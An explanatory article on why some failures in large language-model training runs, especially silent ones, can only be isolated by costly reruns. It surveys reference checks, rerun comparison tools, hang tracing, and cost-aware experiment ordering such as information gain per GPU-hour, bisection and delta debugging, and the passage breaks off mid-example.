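# Diagnosing AI training failures whose causes only costly experiments can isolate

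## Why some training failures cannot be diagnosed from the run itself

Diagnosing a training failure means finding out why a neural network's training run stopped, stalled or produced a worse model than it should have. This is expensive for large language models, since one run can occupy thousands of processors for weeks. It is also slow, because quite different faults can look the same in the logs. An error message at least gives an engineer a place to start. When a new model is just 1% worse than last month's, there are several possible causes, and often the only way to narrow them down is to train something again with one of them removed. Some companies now give part of this work to agents, which are language models that run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the checking system Amazon uses to do this.

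### What happens in a training run

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Text goes in as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss measures how badly it did:

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ log p_θ(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the weights, xᵢ for the token that actually came next, and N for the number of tokens. A loss of 2.3 means the model gave the right token a probability of about 10%, on geometric average.

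Training repeats one step a great many times. The program takes a batch of text from the shuffled data, computes the loss, computes the gradient (how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly) and moves the weights a little way downhill. An optimizer decides how far. The common choice, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight, m for the gradient and v for its square, and then updates

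θ ← θ − η · ( m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λθ )

where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay (a steady pull towards zero) and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The hats mark a correction that depends on how many steps have gone by. The optimizer therefore has a state of its own. A checkpoint, the saved state from which a run can resume, has to hold that state as well as the weights and the position in the data. If one of these comes back wrong, the resumed run is a different run, usually with no error message.

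Large models do not fit on one graphics processor (GPU), so engineers split the work. In data parallelism, copies of the model process different slices of the batch and combine their gradients. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different GPUs, and tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across GPUs. The GPUs must exchange partial results many times per step, and a faulty exchange can produce a wrong sum without raising an error. *TTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for checking distributed training, gives examples: an operation receives outdated or wrongly scaled input, the wrong group of GPUs communicates, or a sum across GPUs never takes place, so each GPU continues with only its part of the total.

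Training code runs on top of the framework, the numerical libraries, the operating system and the network. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Flare* that three kinds of team at Ant Group look after different layers of this stack, and that they often have to work together before anyone knows which layer is at fault.

### Loud, visible and silent failures

Some failures are obvious. The job crashes, it hangs because one GPU is waiting for a message that never arrives, or the loss becomes NaN ("not a number") after an undefined operation such as 0 × log 0. Such failures are routine in large runs. *L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites 466 failures in 54 days during Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs. The paper itself studies 428 failed training jobs on a cloud vendor's production platform, of which 57.5% crashed in mid-training, 21.3% failed to launch, and 16.6% hung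 or slowed down.

A training failure can be obvious and still be hard to diagnose. *An Empirical Study on Program Failures of Deep Learning Jobs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) classified 4,960 failed jobs at Microsoft. NaN losses accounted for only 24 of them but were among the hardest to diagnose. In one fine-tuning job, the loss became NaN long after training had begun. The developer attributed this to a flaw in the pre-trained weights, but such failures could also come from too high a learning rate or an abnormal value in the data. The researchers found NaN failures very difficult to reproduce, so fixing them depended largely on the developer's experience.

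In a visible degradation, the job keeps running but a training curve looks wrong. The loss may fall too slowly, or it may jump suddenly, which is called a loss spike. The run may recover from a spike or diverge permanently. Meta's OPT-175B had 17 "loss explosions", according to the conference slides for *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025).

A silent failure raises no error, and the loss keeps falling even though the model being trained or served is worse or wrong. The standard example, also in those slides, is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. Its loss curve looked healthy while weights drifted apart across the GPUs, which made the checkpoints invalid. The team took 10 days to notice the fault, during which the 384 GPUs ran for about 92,000 GPU-hours, and 4 more days to diagnose and fix it.

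It is hard to say how common silent failures are, because they can go unnoticed. *torchtest2* (2026) examines a small sample of 28 reproduced bugs in PyTorch, the most widely used training framework. Of these, 13 raised an exception, 9 were silent, and 6 turned out to be questions rather than bugs. No test of the model alone could have caught 6 of the 9 silent bugs, because they were in the surrounding code, for instance in a routine that shuffled inputs and labels independently.

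### One symptom, many causes

The natural first step is to read the logs, the text that every process writes as it runs. In the L4 study, Jiang and colleagues found that logs alone were enough to diagnose 53.9% of the failures. Another 36.0% required logs together with other measurements, such as network packet loss or GPU utilization, and logs did not help with the remaining 10.1%. The logs averaged 16.92 GB per failure, and severity labels are a poor guide to the relevant lines. In a sample of 100 failures, only 54.8% of the lines that pointed to the fault were labeled "error".

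Those results cover failures that somebody could see. A loss that ends up slightly too high leaves nothing in the logs except the loss itself. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) describes the usual training metrics as coarse, noisy and of little use for diagnosing many errors.

Suppose a team trains a model twice, a month apart. The first run ends at a loss of 2.30 and the second at 2.32. The data order, random starting weights, number format, an optimizer setting and the machines all changed between the runs. Any of these changes could account for the gap. If one of them alone caused it, reversing only that change should close the gap, while reversing only one of the others should not.

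| Suspect | How it could raise the loss | Prediction if the team reverts it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Data order | Poor or difficult text arrives at a worse moment | The old shuffle restores 2.30. A third shuffle may do so as well, and then the order was bad luck, not a fault |
| Initialization | Different random starting weights lead to a slightly worse model | The old starting weights restore 2.30, but only in a run from step 0, since every later checkpoint already carries the effect |
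| Precision | In the 16-bit format bf16, an update smaller than about 0.2% of a weight rounds away to nothing | The old format closes the gap, whatever the shuffle or the machines |
| Optimizer setting | Weight decay acts on parameters it should spare, as happened with BloombergGPT | The old setting closes the gap, and the new one reopens it every time |
| Faulty chip | One GPU now and then returns a wrong number | The same job on other machines reaches 2.30, while repeats on the suspect machines disagree with one another |

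The two loss curves cannot decide between these rows. Five things that each have an old and a new value make 2⁵ = 32 possible configurations. The team has observed two of them, all old and all new, and the answer lies in the other 30. If a single change is to blame, five further runs are enough, each with one item reverted. If a revert closes only half the gap, at least two causes are at work. This is the difference between observing and intervening: more logging in the two existing runs would describe both endpoints in finer detail and still leave the mixed configurations untried. (How big a gap must be before it means anything depends on run-to-run noise, and 0.02 may well be too small.)

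Faulty chips can cause training failures. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 GPUs from ByteDance's clusters that suffered from silent data corruption, meaning that they computed wrong results without any hardware alarm. The first symptoms included NaN losses, crashes, shape errors and poor convergence. One crash occurred because two arrays did not match in size. The code at that line was correct, but a defective GPU had miscounted some tokens in an earlier operation. Engineers generally suspected the software first, spent days or weeks on it, and identified the hardware only by ruling out other causes. Passing the usual stress tests does not rule out a faulty GPU, since in ByteDance's experience the tests miss more than 60% of defective ones.

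One of their cases shows that even a rerun can mislead. Engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. Runs 1 and 2 had similar loss spikes, runs 3 and 4 had none, and runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 spiked again at quite different steps. This pattern revealed a hardware fault, because a bug in the code would normally cause spikes at a consistent point. If somebody had edited a suspicious line of code before run 3, the two clean runs that followed would have made the edit look like the fix. A root cause, in the strict sense, is therefore a fault whose removal makes the failure disappear and whose return brings it back. The second condition matters because an intermittent failure can disappear by chance.

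Some experimental evidence also suggests that different causes can produce the same symptom. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, disturbed training runs in several ways, for example with a sudden jump in the learning rate, noise in the weights or reversed gradients. They tracked how far the gradients of different batches point in a common direction. This agreement collapsed immediately and in a very similar way under each type of disturbance, so an engineer watching that signal could tell that something had happened but little about the cause. The aftermath differed, with an index of spike intensity of 5.0 after the learning-rate jump, 7.0 after the weight noise and 219 after the gradient reversal. A second signal can thus separate some causes without further experiments, though 5 and 7 would be hard to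 tell apart in a live run, where nobody knows the moment or the type of the disturbance. The work is a preprint, and it tested only disturbances that the researchers had introduced themselves.

### What it costs to intervene

An ablation removes or reverts one component and compares the result with an otherwise identical run. Developers use ablations to choose designs as well as to find faults. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* describes an ablation for the company's small language model of that name. The company trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens to test whether a memory-saving form of attention did any harm. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of arithmetic operations in a training run as 6 × parameters × tokens, which here gives 1.8 × 10²¹. If a GPU sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the run takes about 1,700 GPU-hours. The *Smol Training Playbook Reading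 Note* (2025) records that most of the team's ablations used a model with 1 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens, which on the same assumption takes about 250 GPU-hours each.

A controlled rerun repeats a training job, from the start or from a checkpoint, with exactly one thing changed. Larger jobs take more compute to rerun. The average job in the L4 study used 941 accelerators, so one day of rerun takes about 22,600 accelerator-hours. Llama 3 405B used 16,384 GPUs, so one day takes about 393,000 GPU-hours, and repeating the complete run from step 0 takes about 21 million.

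A small-scale proxy is a smaller or shorter run meant to show the same failure as the large one. An ablation on a small model may also serve as a proxy for a large one. Proxies can use very little compute. Wen and colleagues, for example, traced one out-of-memory error with a check that took about half a node-hour, or 4 GPU-hours. But the fault may not appear at small scale.

Rare faults take even more compute to find. Zheng and colleagues estimated how much is needed to find a defective GPU by the standard method of replaying the training job. If the GPU visibly disturbs every step, the search takes 0.029% of the compute of a full training run. If it disturbs one step in a thousand, the search takes 29%, and at one in ten thousand it takes as much compute as 2.9 full runs, which is impractical.

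### The burden in two field studies

The L4 study covers 428 failures from May 2023 to April 2024. Diagnosis took 34.7 hours on average, 41.9% of cases took more than a day, and 89.9% required engineers to go through logs by hand. If a job of average size kept its machines for those 34.7 hours, it would waste about 33,000 accelerator-hours, though a platform can lend idle machines to others. The 34.7-hour average does not describe training failures in general, because users normally reported a problem only after failing to fix it themselves, which excluded most of the easy cases.

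The Microsoft study is older and its jobs were much smaller. Zhang and colleagues sampled 400 failures from three weeks in October 2018 and added up the GPU time each job had used before it failed. Failures during initialization made up 30.8% of the sample but used 0.9% of the GPU time, while failures during model evaluation, the last stage of a job, made up 24% of the sample and used 81% of the time. One job in the study ran for 40 hours on four GPUs and then stopped because the path to its test images was wrong.

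That job lost 160 GPU-hours, though diagnosing the fault would have taken about a minute. The 81% therefore measures how late faults come to light and is little evidence of how hard they are to explain. This is a reason to test the final stage before running the long one, and four of the six developers the researchers interviewed admitted to paying too little attention to validation and evaluation when they tested. The interviews also include harder cases, in which developers could not reproduce a failure on a local machine, so they repeatedly changed something, resubmitted the job and watched.

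Neither study covers silent failures in much depth. Nearly all the symptoms in the L4 reports were failed launches, crashes, hangs and slowdowns. Zhang and colleagues left out jobs that finished with wrong results because they had no way of knowing the right ones. One of the few public figures for the total compute spent on experiments and debugging comes from SmolLM3, whose main run had to restart at around one trillion tokens. Ablations and debugging took more than 160,000 GPU-hours, over half as many as the final training run, according to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of the team's own account.

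## Narrowing the search before any rerun

Engineers can learn a lot about a failed job before rerunning it. They can read its code and the records it left on every machine, and they can run many of its parts on a single node or even on an ordinary processor (CPU). Wen and colleagues built Plumbline, Amazon's checking system, on this basis. Each of its separate checks compares one part of training with a reference, which is a correct result obtained independently of the code under test. A coding agent runs the checks on newly released models before teams train them, and uses the same checks to look for the cause when a run fails.

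### From the whole run to a line of code

A distributed job consists of many processes, usually one per GPU, which engineers call ranks. When one rank goes wrong, the others mostly wait for it, so the log of any single rank can be misleading. Plumbline's agent therefore starts from the records of all ranks. It forms a hypothesis and narrows it from the whole run to a rank and a phase of the step, then to a component such as attention, then to one operation or tensor, and finally to a line of code. At each level it picks the test that needs the fewest resources to disprove the hypothesis, which may be a check on fewer nodes or a single operation run on a CPU.

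In the first multi-node run of the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, every GPU was busy, no rank logged anything, and step 0 never finished. One exchange of data in the backward pass was still pending on a single rank. Knowing this narrows the search from the whole run to one rank and one operation.

Plumbline still requires some reruns. Of its five recording tools, only one works on what the failed job has already written. The other four (PyTorch's flight recorder, memory snapshot and profiler, and a dump of the Python call stack) add overhead, so the agent switches them on only in a separate rerun. The failed job must also run once more at the end, with one change and no debugging tools, to confirm the cause or the fix. The small tests spare engineers the full-scale runs they would otherwise use to test wrong hypotheses.

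People still make several decisions. The agent chooses what to run but cannot change the pass/fail rules, which stay fixed within each version of the system. A human reviewer approves its plan and decides on any rerun outside it. A second agent rebuilds each finding from the raw records before the reviewer confirms it. If the first agent runs out of hypotheses that a single job could test, the reviewer decides what happens next. Each diagnosis ends with a proposal for the check that would use the fewest resources to catch the same problem again, and the next version includes that check if the reviewer agrees.

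### An out-of-memory error on eight nodes

In the most detailed example, the published recipe for the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash had run without trouble on rows of a few hundred tokens. On a more realistic workload, with rows of up to 4,914 tokens, the eight-node job ran out of memory in its first backward pass. The records showed that every rank in the last pipeline stage had requested a single block of hundreds of GiB, more than twice its free memory, but the name of the operation wasn't in the logs. The size of the request, and its growth with the rows, suggested an operation whose memory use rises faster than row length.

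The agent ran a check with long rows on a single node, and the error recurred in about three minutes. It also recurred under other parallel settings. The failure therefore did not require pipeline parallelism or communication between nodes, two of the more troublesome possible causes.

Reading the code then led to the model's sparse attention, in which each token uses only some of the stored entries. The forward pass picks them from an expanded view, which makes the same data appear once for every token without copying it. The backward pass, however, allocated a real gradient for the whole view. Its size in bytes is

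(b · L) × (b · n_kv) × 512 × 2

for b rows of L tokens processed together, with n_kv stored entries per row and 512 two-byte values per entry. Suppose b = 4 and there is one entry per token. Rows of 300 tokens then need about 1.4 GiB, while rows of 4,914 tokens need about 368 GiB. This is why the short rows had caused no trouble.

A small CPU run confirmed that the operation creates this gradient. After accounting for the memory allocator's rounding to 2 MiB, the formula matched all 16 logged requests exactly. This is strong evidence for the formula because, under the same assumptions, one extra token per row changes the request by about 150 MiB for the longest sequences. A wrong formula is therefore unlikely to match all 16 values by chance.

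This was a favorable case, though, because the fault was deterministic and appeared in the first step. Even repeating the eight-node job would have taken fairly little compute. Ten minutes on 64 GPUs is about 11 GPU-hours, compared with 4 for the whole single-node check. The check therefore saved a modest amount of compute, and its larger benefit was ruling out possible causes. Wen and colleagues don't report how much compute their other diagnoses took.

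### The step check

The single-node test in that case was Plumbline's step check, which compares one training step with a reference. In an example from *TTrace*, the loss curves of a correct and a faulty run separate visibly only after 4,000 iterations.

The check uses the first layers of the released model, with their real weights, and includes at least one layer of every type. It runs one step on fixed rows of text through the framework's own training command, normally with one setting of the published recipe changed. It then runs the same step in the model's own implementation, usually the Hugging Face code, in 32-bit precision on a CPU and with each document by itself. The reference thus shares no GPU kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip) and no parallel layout with the framework. For each layer group, meaning the parameters of one component, the check computes

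s = ‖g − g_ref‖₂ / ‖g_ref‖₂

where g is the framework's gradient and g_ref is the reference's. The group fails if

s > 4 · max(F₁, F₂)

F₁, the run-to-run noise floor, is the value of s between two runs of the unchanged recipe. F₂, the precision floor, is the value of s between the reference in bf16 and the reference in 32-bit. The same check applies to the worst document's loss per token.

To illustrate how sensitive the check is, suppose F₁ = 0.002 and F₂ = 0.01, which makes the limit 0.04. If a bug multiplies part of a group's gradient by 8, and that part accounts for a fraction f of the squared norm of the correct gradient, then s = 7√f. This exceeds the limit once f is above about 0.003%, so the bug is hard to miss even if it affects only a small part of the group. A bug that changes the same part by only 1% gives s = 0.01√f, which is always below the limit, so it never fails the check.

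Wen and colleagues calibrated the rule on three models in three frameworks. Without a known defect, the unchanged recipe's error was at most 3.44 times the larger floor. Where a step had a known defect and failed, the error was at least 4.35 times the floor. The limit of 4 separates these two groups, but the gap is narrow. The second figure is also less informative than it looks, because it covers only defects that failed and so had to be above 4. A defect with an error of 3 times the floor would have passed and been left out of the figure.

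Work at Microsoft Research also supports comparing gradients, not just outputs. *SIGMA* (2025), a paper about training on new types of AI accelerator, compares individual model components with the same components on an established platform. After ten optimizer steps, the attention module's outputs on the two platforms had a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but the similarity was only 0.58 for the gradients and 0.16 for the parameters. A test of the outputs alone would have missed a serious error.

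The same comparison also flagged two components that merely used a different random number generator, so a low score does not always mean a fault. Cosine similarity also ignores scale, so a gradient exactly eight times too large scores a perfect 1, while Plumbline's relative error would be 7.

The step check requires a trusted reference. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no Hugging Face implementation at the versions Wen and colleagues tested, so nobody could check its layers this way. They are considering the model's inference code as a substitute, but that code covers only the forward pass, so it would miss errors like the attention error at Microsoft. The check also cannot detect bugs in the Hugging Face code when the framework itself runs that code, because the bugs affect both sides of the comparison equally.

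### What the checks found

Most of Plumbline's other checks need no tolerance because they have exactly one right answer. The data check runs every row of text through the framework's pipeline on a CPU and compares the tokens and labels with those from the official template. Another check fills all parameters with NaN before loading a checkpoint, so any parameter the loader skips stays NaN. A third trains for one step at a learning rate of zero and then exports the model, whose weights must match the originals bit for bit. For the optimizer, the system recomputes the update in higher precision. It also plants a fault in a copy of the input, and the check passes only if it detects this fault.

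Finally, convergence checks run the full recipe, including 100 steps on each of three representative workloads. They pass if the run follows its recipe and trains stably.

Between September and October 2026, the team applied all this to 13 combinations of five models and three frameworks. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent.

| What went wrong | Problems (silent) | Where most of them first came to light | Example |
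|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or loss masks differed from the release | 12 (11) | Data check | GLM-5.3-Flash did not learn to end its replies, because the loss left out the final token |
| Layers broke under parallelism, packing or other kernels | 14 (6) | Step check | With tensor parallelism across 8 GPUs, some weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash received 8 times their gradient |
| Failures depended on sequence length | 9 (1) | Convergence checks | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next ran out of memory at step 2 on a workload with a row of 67,877 tokens |
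| Optimizer updates got lost or went to the wrong place | 7 (4) | No single part | 92% of sampled weights that should have changed in a step kept their old value |
| The resumed state differed from the checkpoint | 5 (5) | Save-and-resume check | The optimizer of GLM-5.3-Flash lost its step count, and the loss then differed by up to 3.7% from an uninterrupted run |
| Conversion altered the checkpoint | 10 (5) | Export check | The loader transposed matrices in all 32 experts of gpt-oss-20b |
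| Multi-node jobs hung or failed to launch | 4 (0) | Convergence checks | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next never finished step 0 |

That run's loss looked normal, but simple arithmetic explains why updates were lost. The run used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and kept its weights in bf16, which can round away changes smaller than about 0.2% of a weight. AdamW typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate, so any weight above roughly 0.0025 in magnitude stays the same.

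In the resume example, repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%, so the 3.7% difference was more than a hundred times larger than the noise. Without a measure of the noise, the 3.7% difference would be hard to interpret.

Of the 32 silent problems, comparisons with a reference found 29 first, the agent noticed two while reading the code, and the convergence checks found one. These counts depend partly on the order of the tests, because checks that don't require training happen early. But at least 16 of the 32 problems occurred in runs that passed their convergence checks, so stable training did not rule them out.

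The gpt-oss-20b example slightly overstates the value of the reference checks, because any engineer who knew roughly what loss to expect would have caught the error at the first step. With its matrices transposed, the run started at a loss of 17.08. A correct load gives 1.48, and guessing at random among 200,000 tokens gives about 12.2. The run passed the convergence checks because they test only stability, not the value of the loss.

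The team traced all 61 problems to a cause and confirmed a fix or workaround for each. In 50 cases the diagnosis went down to the code. The causes often lay far from the symptoms. For example, one hang occurred because, for short documents, the software selected a kernel that supported only the forward pass. Sensible places to begin a search are the libraries beneath the framework, where 27 of the faults lay, and the parts specific to the new model, such as its type of attention, where 28 problems appeared.

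These are the developers' own results on their own system, and nobody knows how many faults the checks missed. The count is also somewhat inflated, because the same mistake in two frameworks counts as two problems. There is some outside confirmation, since upstream projects have fixed or received reports of 42 of the 61 problems, and people outside the team raised 34 of those first.

### Other places to find a reference

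A reference can also come from other training programs. Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, which infers invariants (rules that should hold throughout training) from programs that work well. A useful invariant for BLOOM, whose weights drifted apart across GPUs, would have been that copies of the same weight stay identical. TrainCheck looks for violations while a job runs, so it requires no second run. In a test, it detected 18 of 20 reproduced silent errors.

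*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses another run of the same training job as the reference. The system, which ByteDance uses in production, compares the two runs operation by operation and requires their results to match bit for bit. It finds the first matched operation whose inputs or outputs differ between the runs. The fault should be at or near that operation, however similar the loss curves look.

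This works only if harmless differences are removed first. Adding floating-point numbers in a different order gives slightly different sums, so OpGuard fixes that order, along with the random seeds, the data order and the choice of library kernels. It does not fix the timing of custom code, so a result that still changes with the timing points to a bug such as a race condition, where the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first. Storing every tensor would slow training by a factor of about 3,000, so OpGuard records only a short fingerprint of each. Its normal debugging mode slows a job by 25% to 45%.

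A race condition caused the failure that motivated OpGuard. In a vision-language training run on about a thousand GPUs, a gradient-norm alert went off after more than 3,000 steps. Engineers spent five days changing settings and swapping kernels without finding the cause, which was an old PyTorch kernel that occasionally corrupted a few rows of the embedding table (the weights that turn tokens into vectors). The two runs being compared first diverged at step 3081, where their losses differed by 0.00001. When the problem recurred in a later run, an early version of OpGuard flagged the first operation that read the table after the corruption. A small code change then confirmed that the kernel was the source.

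ByteDance's engineers have used OpGuard on 20 difficult production failures. For the 11 with reliable records, the median time to a diagnosis was four days by hand and five minutes with OpGuard. These times are not quite comparable. The manual time starts when somebody opens a ticket, while the OpGuard time is an engineer's estimate of how long it took to open the results, look at the first difference and confirm it. The OpGuard time also excludes the two instrumented runs. OpGuard shortens the human part of the work, but engineers still have to replay both executions from a shared checkpoint.

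Zhou and colleagues tested whether the comparison has to be exact by dropping the controls on randomness and accepting small differences. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, OpGuard found the exact operation in 10 of the 20 cases, and with 10⁻³ in only 7. Because they changed two things at once, the test does not show how much of the drop in performance is due to the tolerance alone. They also tried *TTrace*, which accepts small numerical differences, on the same 20 failures. It flagged 11 and on average narrowed the fault to about seven modules. This comparison probably shows *TTrace* at its worst, since it was run by the developers of a rival tool on cases that had reached them because they were difficult.

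Wen and colleagues have a different objection to references of this kind. When a framework first supports a new model, all its runs share the new code. Two runs with the same wrong tensor match perfectly, so OpGuard would report no difference. OpGuard can compare different frameworks, which weakens the objection, but both have to use the same precision and add numbers in the same order. Plumbline would almost certainly have missed the embedding bug, which corrupted a few numbers under rare token patterns. I think the two approaches are more complementary than competing, because a new model needs an outside reference, while an intermittent fault in a job that used to work needs an exact comparison of runs.

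*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses symbolic reasoning to prove, without a second run, that a plan for splitting a model across GPUs is equivalent to the model on a single device. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the proof does not cover the implementation or what happens at runtime, so a correct plan can still run on a faulty kernel or a defective chip.

### Jobs that hang or slow down

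If a job has hung, comparing its ranks can help find the faulty one. Flare, the tracing system that Cui and colleagues developed for Ant Group, first compares the call stacks, which show what function each process was in. If most ranks are waiting in a communication function and one has stopped somewhere else, that one is the suspect. If all of them are stuck in the same communication function, the stacks can't distinguish them, so Flare attaches a debugger to the hung processes and reads how many steps of the exchange each link between GPUs has completed. The link that has completed the fewest steps points to the faulty machine. This takes no more than five minutes, whereas the usual method, killing the job and testing communication across all GPUs, can take over half an hour on a thousand GPUs.

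Slowdowns are harder to detect when there is no sudden drop in speed, since last month's job may have used a different model and different data. Flare measures, among other things, the delay between the CPU issuing an operation and the GPU starting it. A short delay is a bad sign because it means the GPU is idle and starts each operation at once, whereas in a healthy job the CPU works well ahead and operations queue up. Flare compares the job's distribution of delays with those of earlier healthy jobs. It uses the largest difference between the healthy jobs as the noise floor and raises a warning if the new job differs by more than that.

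All this depends on recording the right data before anything goes wrong. PyTorch's profiler wrote 5.5 GB per training step for a model with 70 billion parameters on 512 GPUs, which is too much data to leave the profiler on all the time. Flare records only selected functions and slowed training by 0.43% on average in tests on up to 1,024 GPUs. It covers crashes, hangs and slowdowns but not wrong results.

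*SIGMA* describes a Microsoft platform that uses a language-model agent for part of this search. When a job's throughput falls well below its usual level, the platform first uses fixed rules to check for known faults. If the rules find none, the agent compares measurements across nodes and forms hypotheses until it has singled out one abnormal node. The platform isolates that node and restarts the job elsewhere. Another agent then writes a rule for the new fault and tests it on past data, so that the next occurrence needs no investigation.

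Average recovery time on the cluster fell from 2.52 hours in March 2025 to about 10 minutes in July, and by then the platform handled 97.8% of hardware failures without human help. It is unclear how much the agent contributed, because the figures cover the whole platform, including the rules and the automatic restarts. The agent's task is also easier than a full diagnosis, because operators can replace a bad node without learning what was wrong with it, while fixing a bug in the code requires finding the bug.

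### Faults that escape the small tests

A reference check can show that the code follows the recipe, but not that the recipe is good. Microsoft's team lost 15 days of training to a poor initialization of the model's feed-forward layers, then spent 14 days diagnosing the problem. In an early version of one of the team's models, the loss diverged only after 25,000 steps, and the design flaw did not show up in smaller models. The code may have been correct in such cases, and a comparison of one step in the first few layers would have passed.

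The team later tested every component numerically before a 75-day run on 2,048 accelerators. That run had only one stability problem, which they solved by changing the formula for balancing load between the model's experts, so this problem too came from the training recipe. They also looked for early warning signs and found that, in a model that had collapsed, the weights of the expert layers were much smaller in the middle of the network than at either end, whereas in four open models they generally grew with depth. This could be a useful clue, but the evidence comes from a single collapsed model.

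A replay on fewer machines can miss a hardware fault simply because it leaves out the faulty machine. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues could not reproduce on 512 machines the silent data corruption they had seen in a job on 1,024.

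## Choosing the next experiment

Several explanations often remain after the checks that need little compute. Each has its own test, and one test can take a hundred or more times as much compute as another. Testing the most likely explanation first can therefore take far more compute than necessary.

### Information per GPU-hour

Entropy measures how uncertain a team is about the cause. If cause i has probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is

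H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

It is 0 when the team is certain and 3 when eight causes are equally likely. The expected information gain of an experiment is the average amount by which its result will lower the entropy:

G = H − Σ P(y) · H_y

Here P(y) is the probability of result y, and H_y is the entropy that remains after that result. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), Lindley derived this measure from Claude Shannon's work on information and applied it to experiments meant to gain knowledge, not to reach a decision. Statisticians use it widely to find optimal designs, as Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer noted in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (2010).

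Cost does not appear in the formula. In *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, Ginebra (2007) describes the usual approach as maximizing information "setting aside experimental costs". Those costs matter to anyone paying for training runs, so a sensible rule is to run the experiment with the highest G per GPU-hour. This rule of thumb accounts only for the next experiment and does not always lead to the cheapest plan.

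Suppose that exactly one of three causes is guilty, and that each test shows for certain whether its own cause is the guilty one.

| Cause | Probability | Cost of its test (GPU-hours) | Expected gain (bits) | Bits per 1,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 10 | 0.72 | 72 |
| B | 0.3 | 200 | 0.88 | 4.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

The initial entropy is 1.49 bits. The test of A has a 0.2 probability of finding the cause, which would reduce the entropy to 0. Otherwise B and C remain, with probabilities of 3/8 and 5/8 and an entropy of 0.95 bits. The expected gain is therefore 1.49 − 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.72 bits.

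C's test has the largest gain but by far the smallest gain per GPU-hour. Of the six possible orders, testing A and then, if necessary, B takes the fewest GPU-hours, with an average of 10 + 0.8 × 200 = 170. The team never has to test C, because if A and B are both ruled out, C must be the cause. Starting with C, the most likely cause, and then testing A if necessary takes an average of 2,000 + 0.5 × 10 = 2,005 GPU-hours.

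Much of that saving comes from blaming C without testing it, which is risky because the real cause may not be on the list. A team that blames C only after removing it and seeing the failure disappear will use 1,170 GPU-hours on average in the order A, B, C, and 2,065 in the order C, A, B. The better order then uses a little over half as many GPU-hours as the other, rather than a twelfth.

The probabilities are guesses, but when the costs are this far apart, even quite bad guesses can give the right order. Testing A before B is cheaper whenever A's probability divided by its cost is higher than B's. If B's probability is 30%, that is true unless A's is below 1.5%.

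### When the rule misleads

A short test is useless if it gives the same result whatever the cause. Suppose A's test is a run of 500 steps, but the symptom takes 5,000 steps to appear. The run will look healthy even if A is the cause, so its true gain is 0 bits and the rule would rank it last. If the team assumes that the test works, it will wrongly treat the healthy run as ruling out A. If it then tests B properly, rules that out too and blames C, it will be wrong in 0.2/0.7, or 29%, of such cases. To avoid this, the team can write down before the run what result it expects under each hypothesis. It can also plant fault A in a healthy run and see whether the short test detects it, much as Plumbline does in its optimizer check.

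Scoring runs one by one can also undervalue them. A run without the suspect component is often uninformative until the team can compare it with a run of the same setup that includes the component. Each run alone may have a gain near zero, even though the two together show whether the component causes the failure. The team should therefore score whole comparisons and count the cost of both runs.

Counting only the GPU-hours that experiments use also ignores the time spent waiting for results. Testing A and B at the same time always uses 210 GPU-hours, 40 more than the average for testing them one after the other. If a paused job is holding 384 GPUs until somebody finds the cause, those idle GPUs waste 40 GPU-hours in about six minutes.

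### Many suspect changes

Sometimes the possible causes are a list of changes. For example, last month's code worked, today's does not, and eight edits separate them. We again assume that only one edit causes the failure, that all are equally likely to be the cause, and that tests are perfect. Bisection applies half of the edits to the old code. If the failure appears, the cause is in that half, and otherwise it is in the other. Halving the remaining edits twice more identifies the cause, so the search takes 3 tests.

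Reverting one edit at a time takes between one and seven tests, because ruling out seven edits leaves the eighth as the cause. The average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7)/8, or about 4.4. A test that splits the eight edits in half gives 1 bit of information, while reverting one of them gives 0.54. Bisection saves few tests with eight edits but many with 64, where it takes 6 tests and single reverts take 32.5 on average.

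Bisection can be slow, however, because each test has to wait for the previous result. If a test takes two days, three rounds take six days, whereas seven reverts on separate machines all finish in two. It is also possible to find the bad edit in two days with only three runs, all started at once. If the edits are numbered 0 to 7, the first run includes edits 1, 3, 5 and 7, the second includes 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third includes 4, 5, 6 and 7. Each edit would cause a different pattern of failures. For instance, edit 5 would spoil the first and third runs, and edit 0 would spoil none. In any of these searches, a single wrong verdict, such as one caused by run-to-run noise, would lead to the wrong edit being blamed.

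Edits can also do harm only in combination. Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, introduced an extension of bisection for this case, called delta debugging. In his example there are eight changes, and the program fails only if it contains both change 3 and change 6. The search goes as follows:

1. Changes 1–4 alone pass, and so do 5–8 alone. All eight together fail, so the failure must need something from each half.
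2. The algorithm keeps 5–8 in place and searches the first half. Adding 1 and 2 passes, adding 3 and 4 fails, and adding 3 alone fails. Change 3 is therefore necessary.
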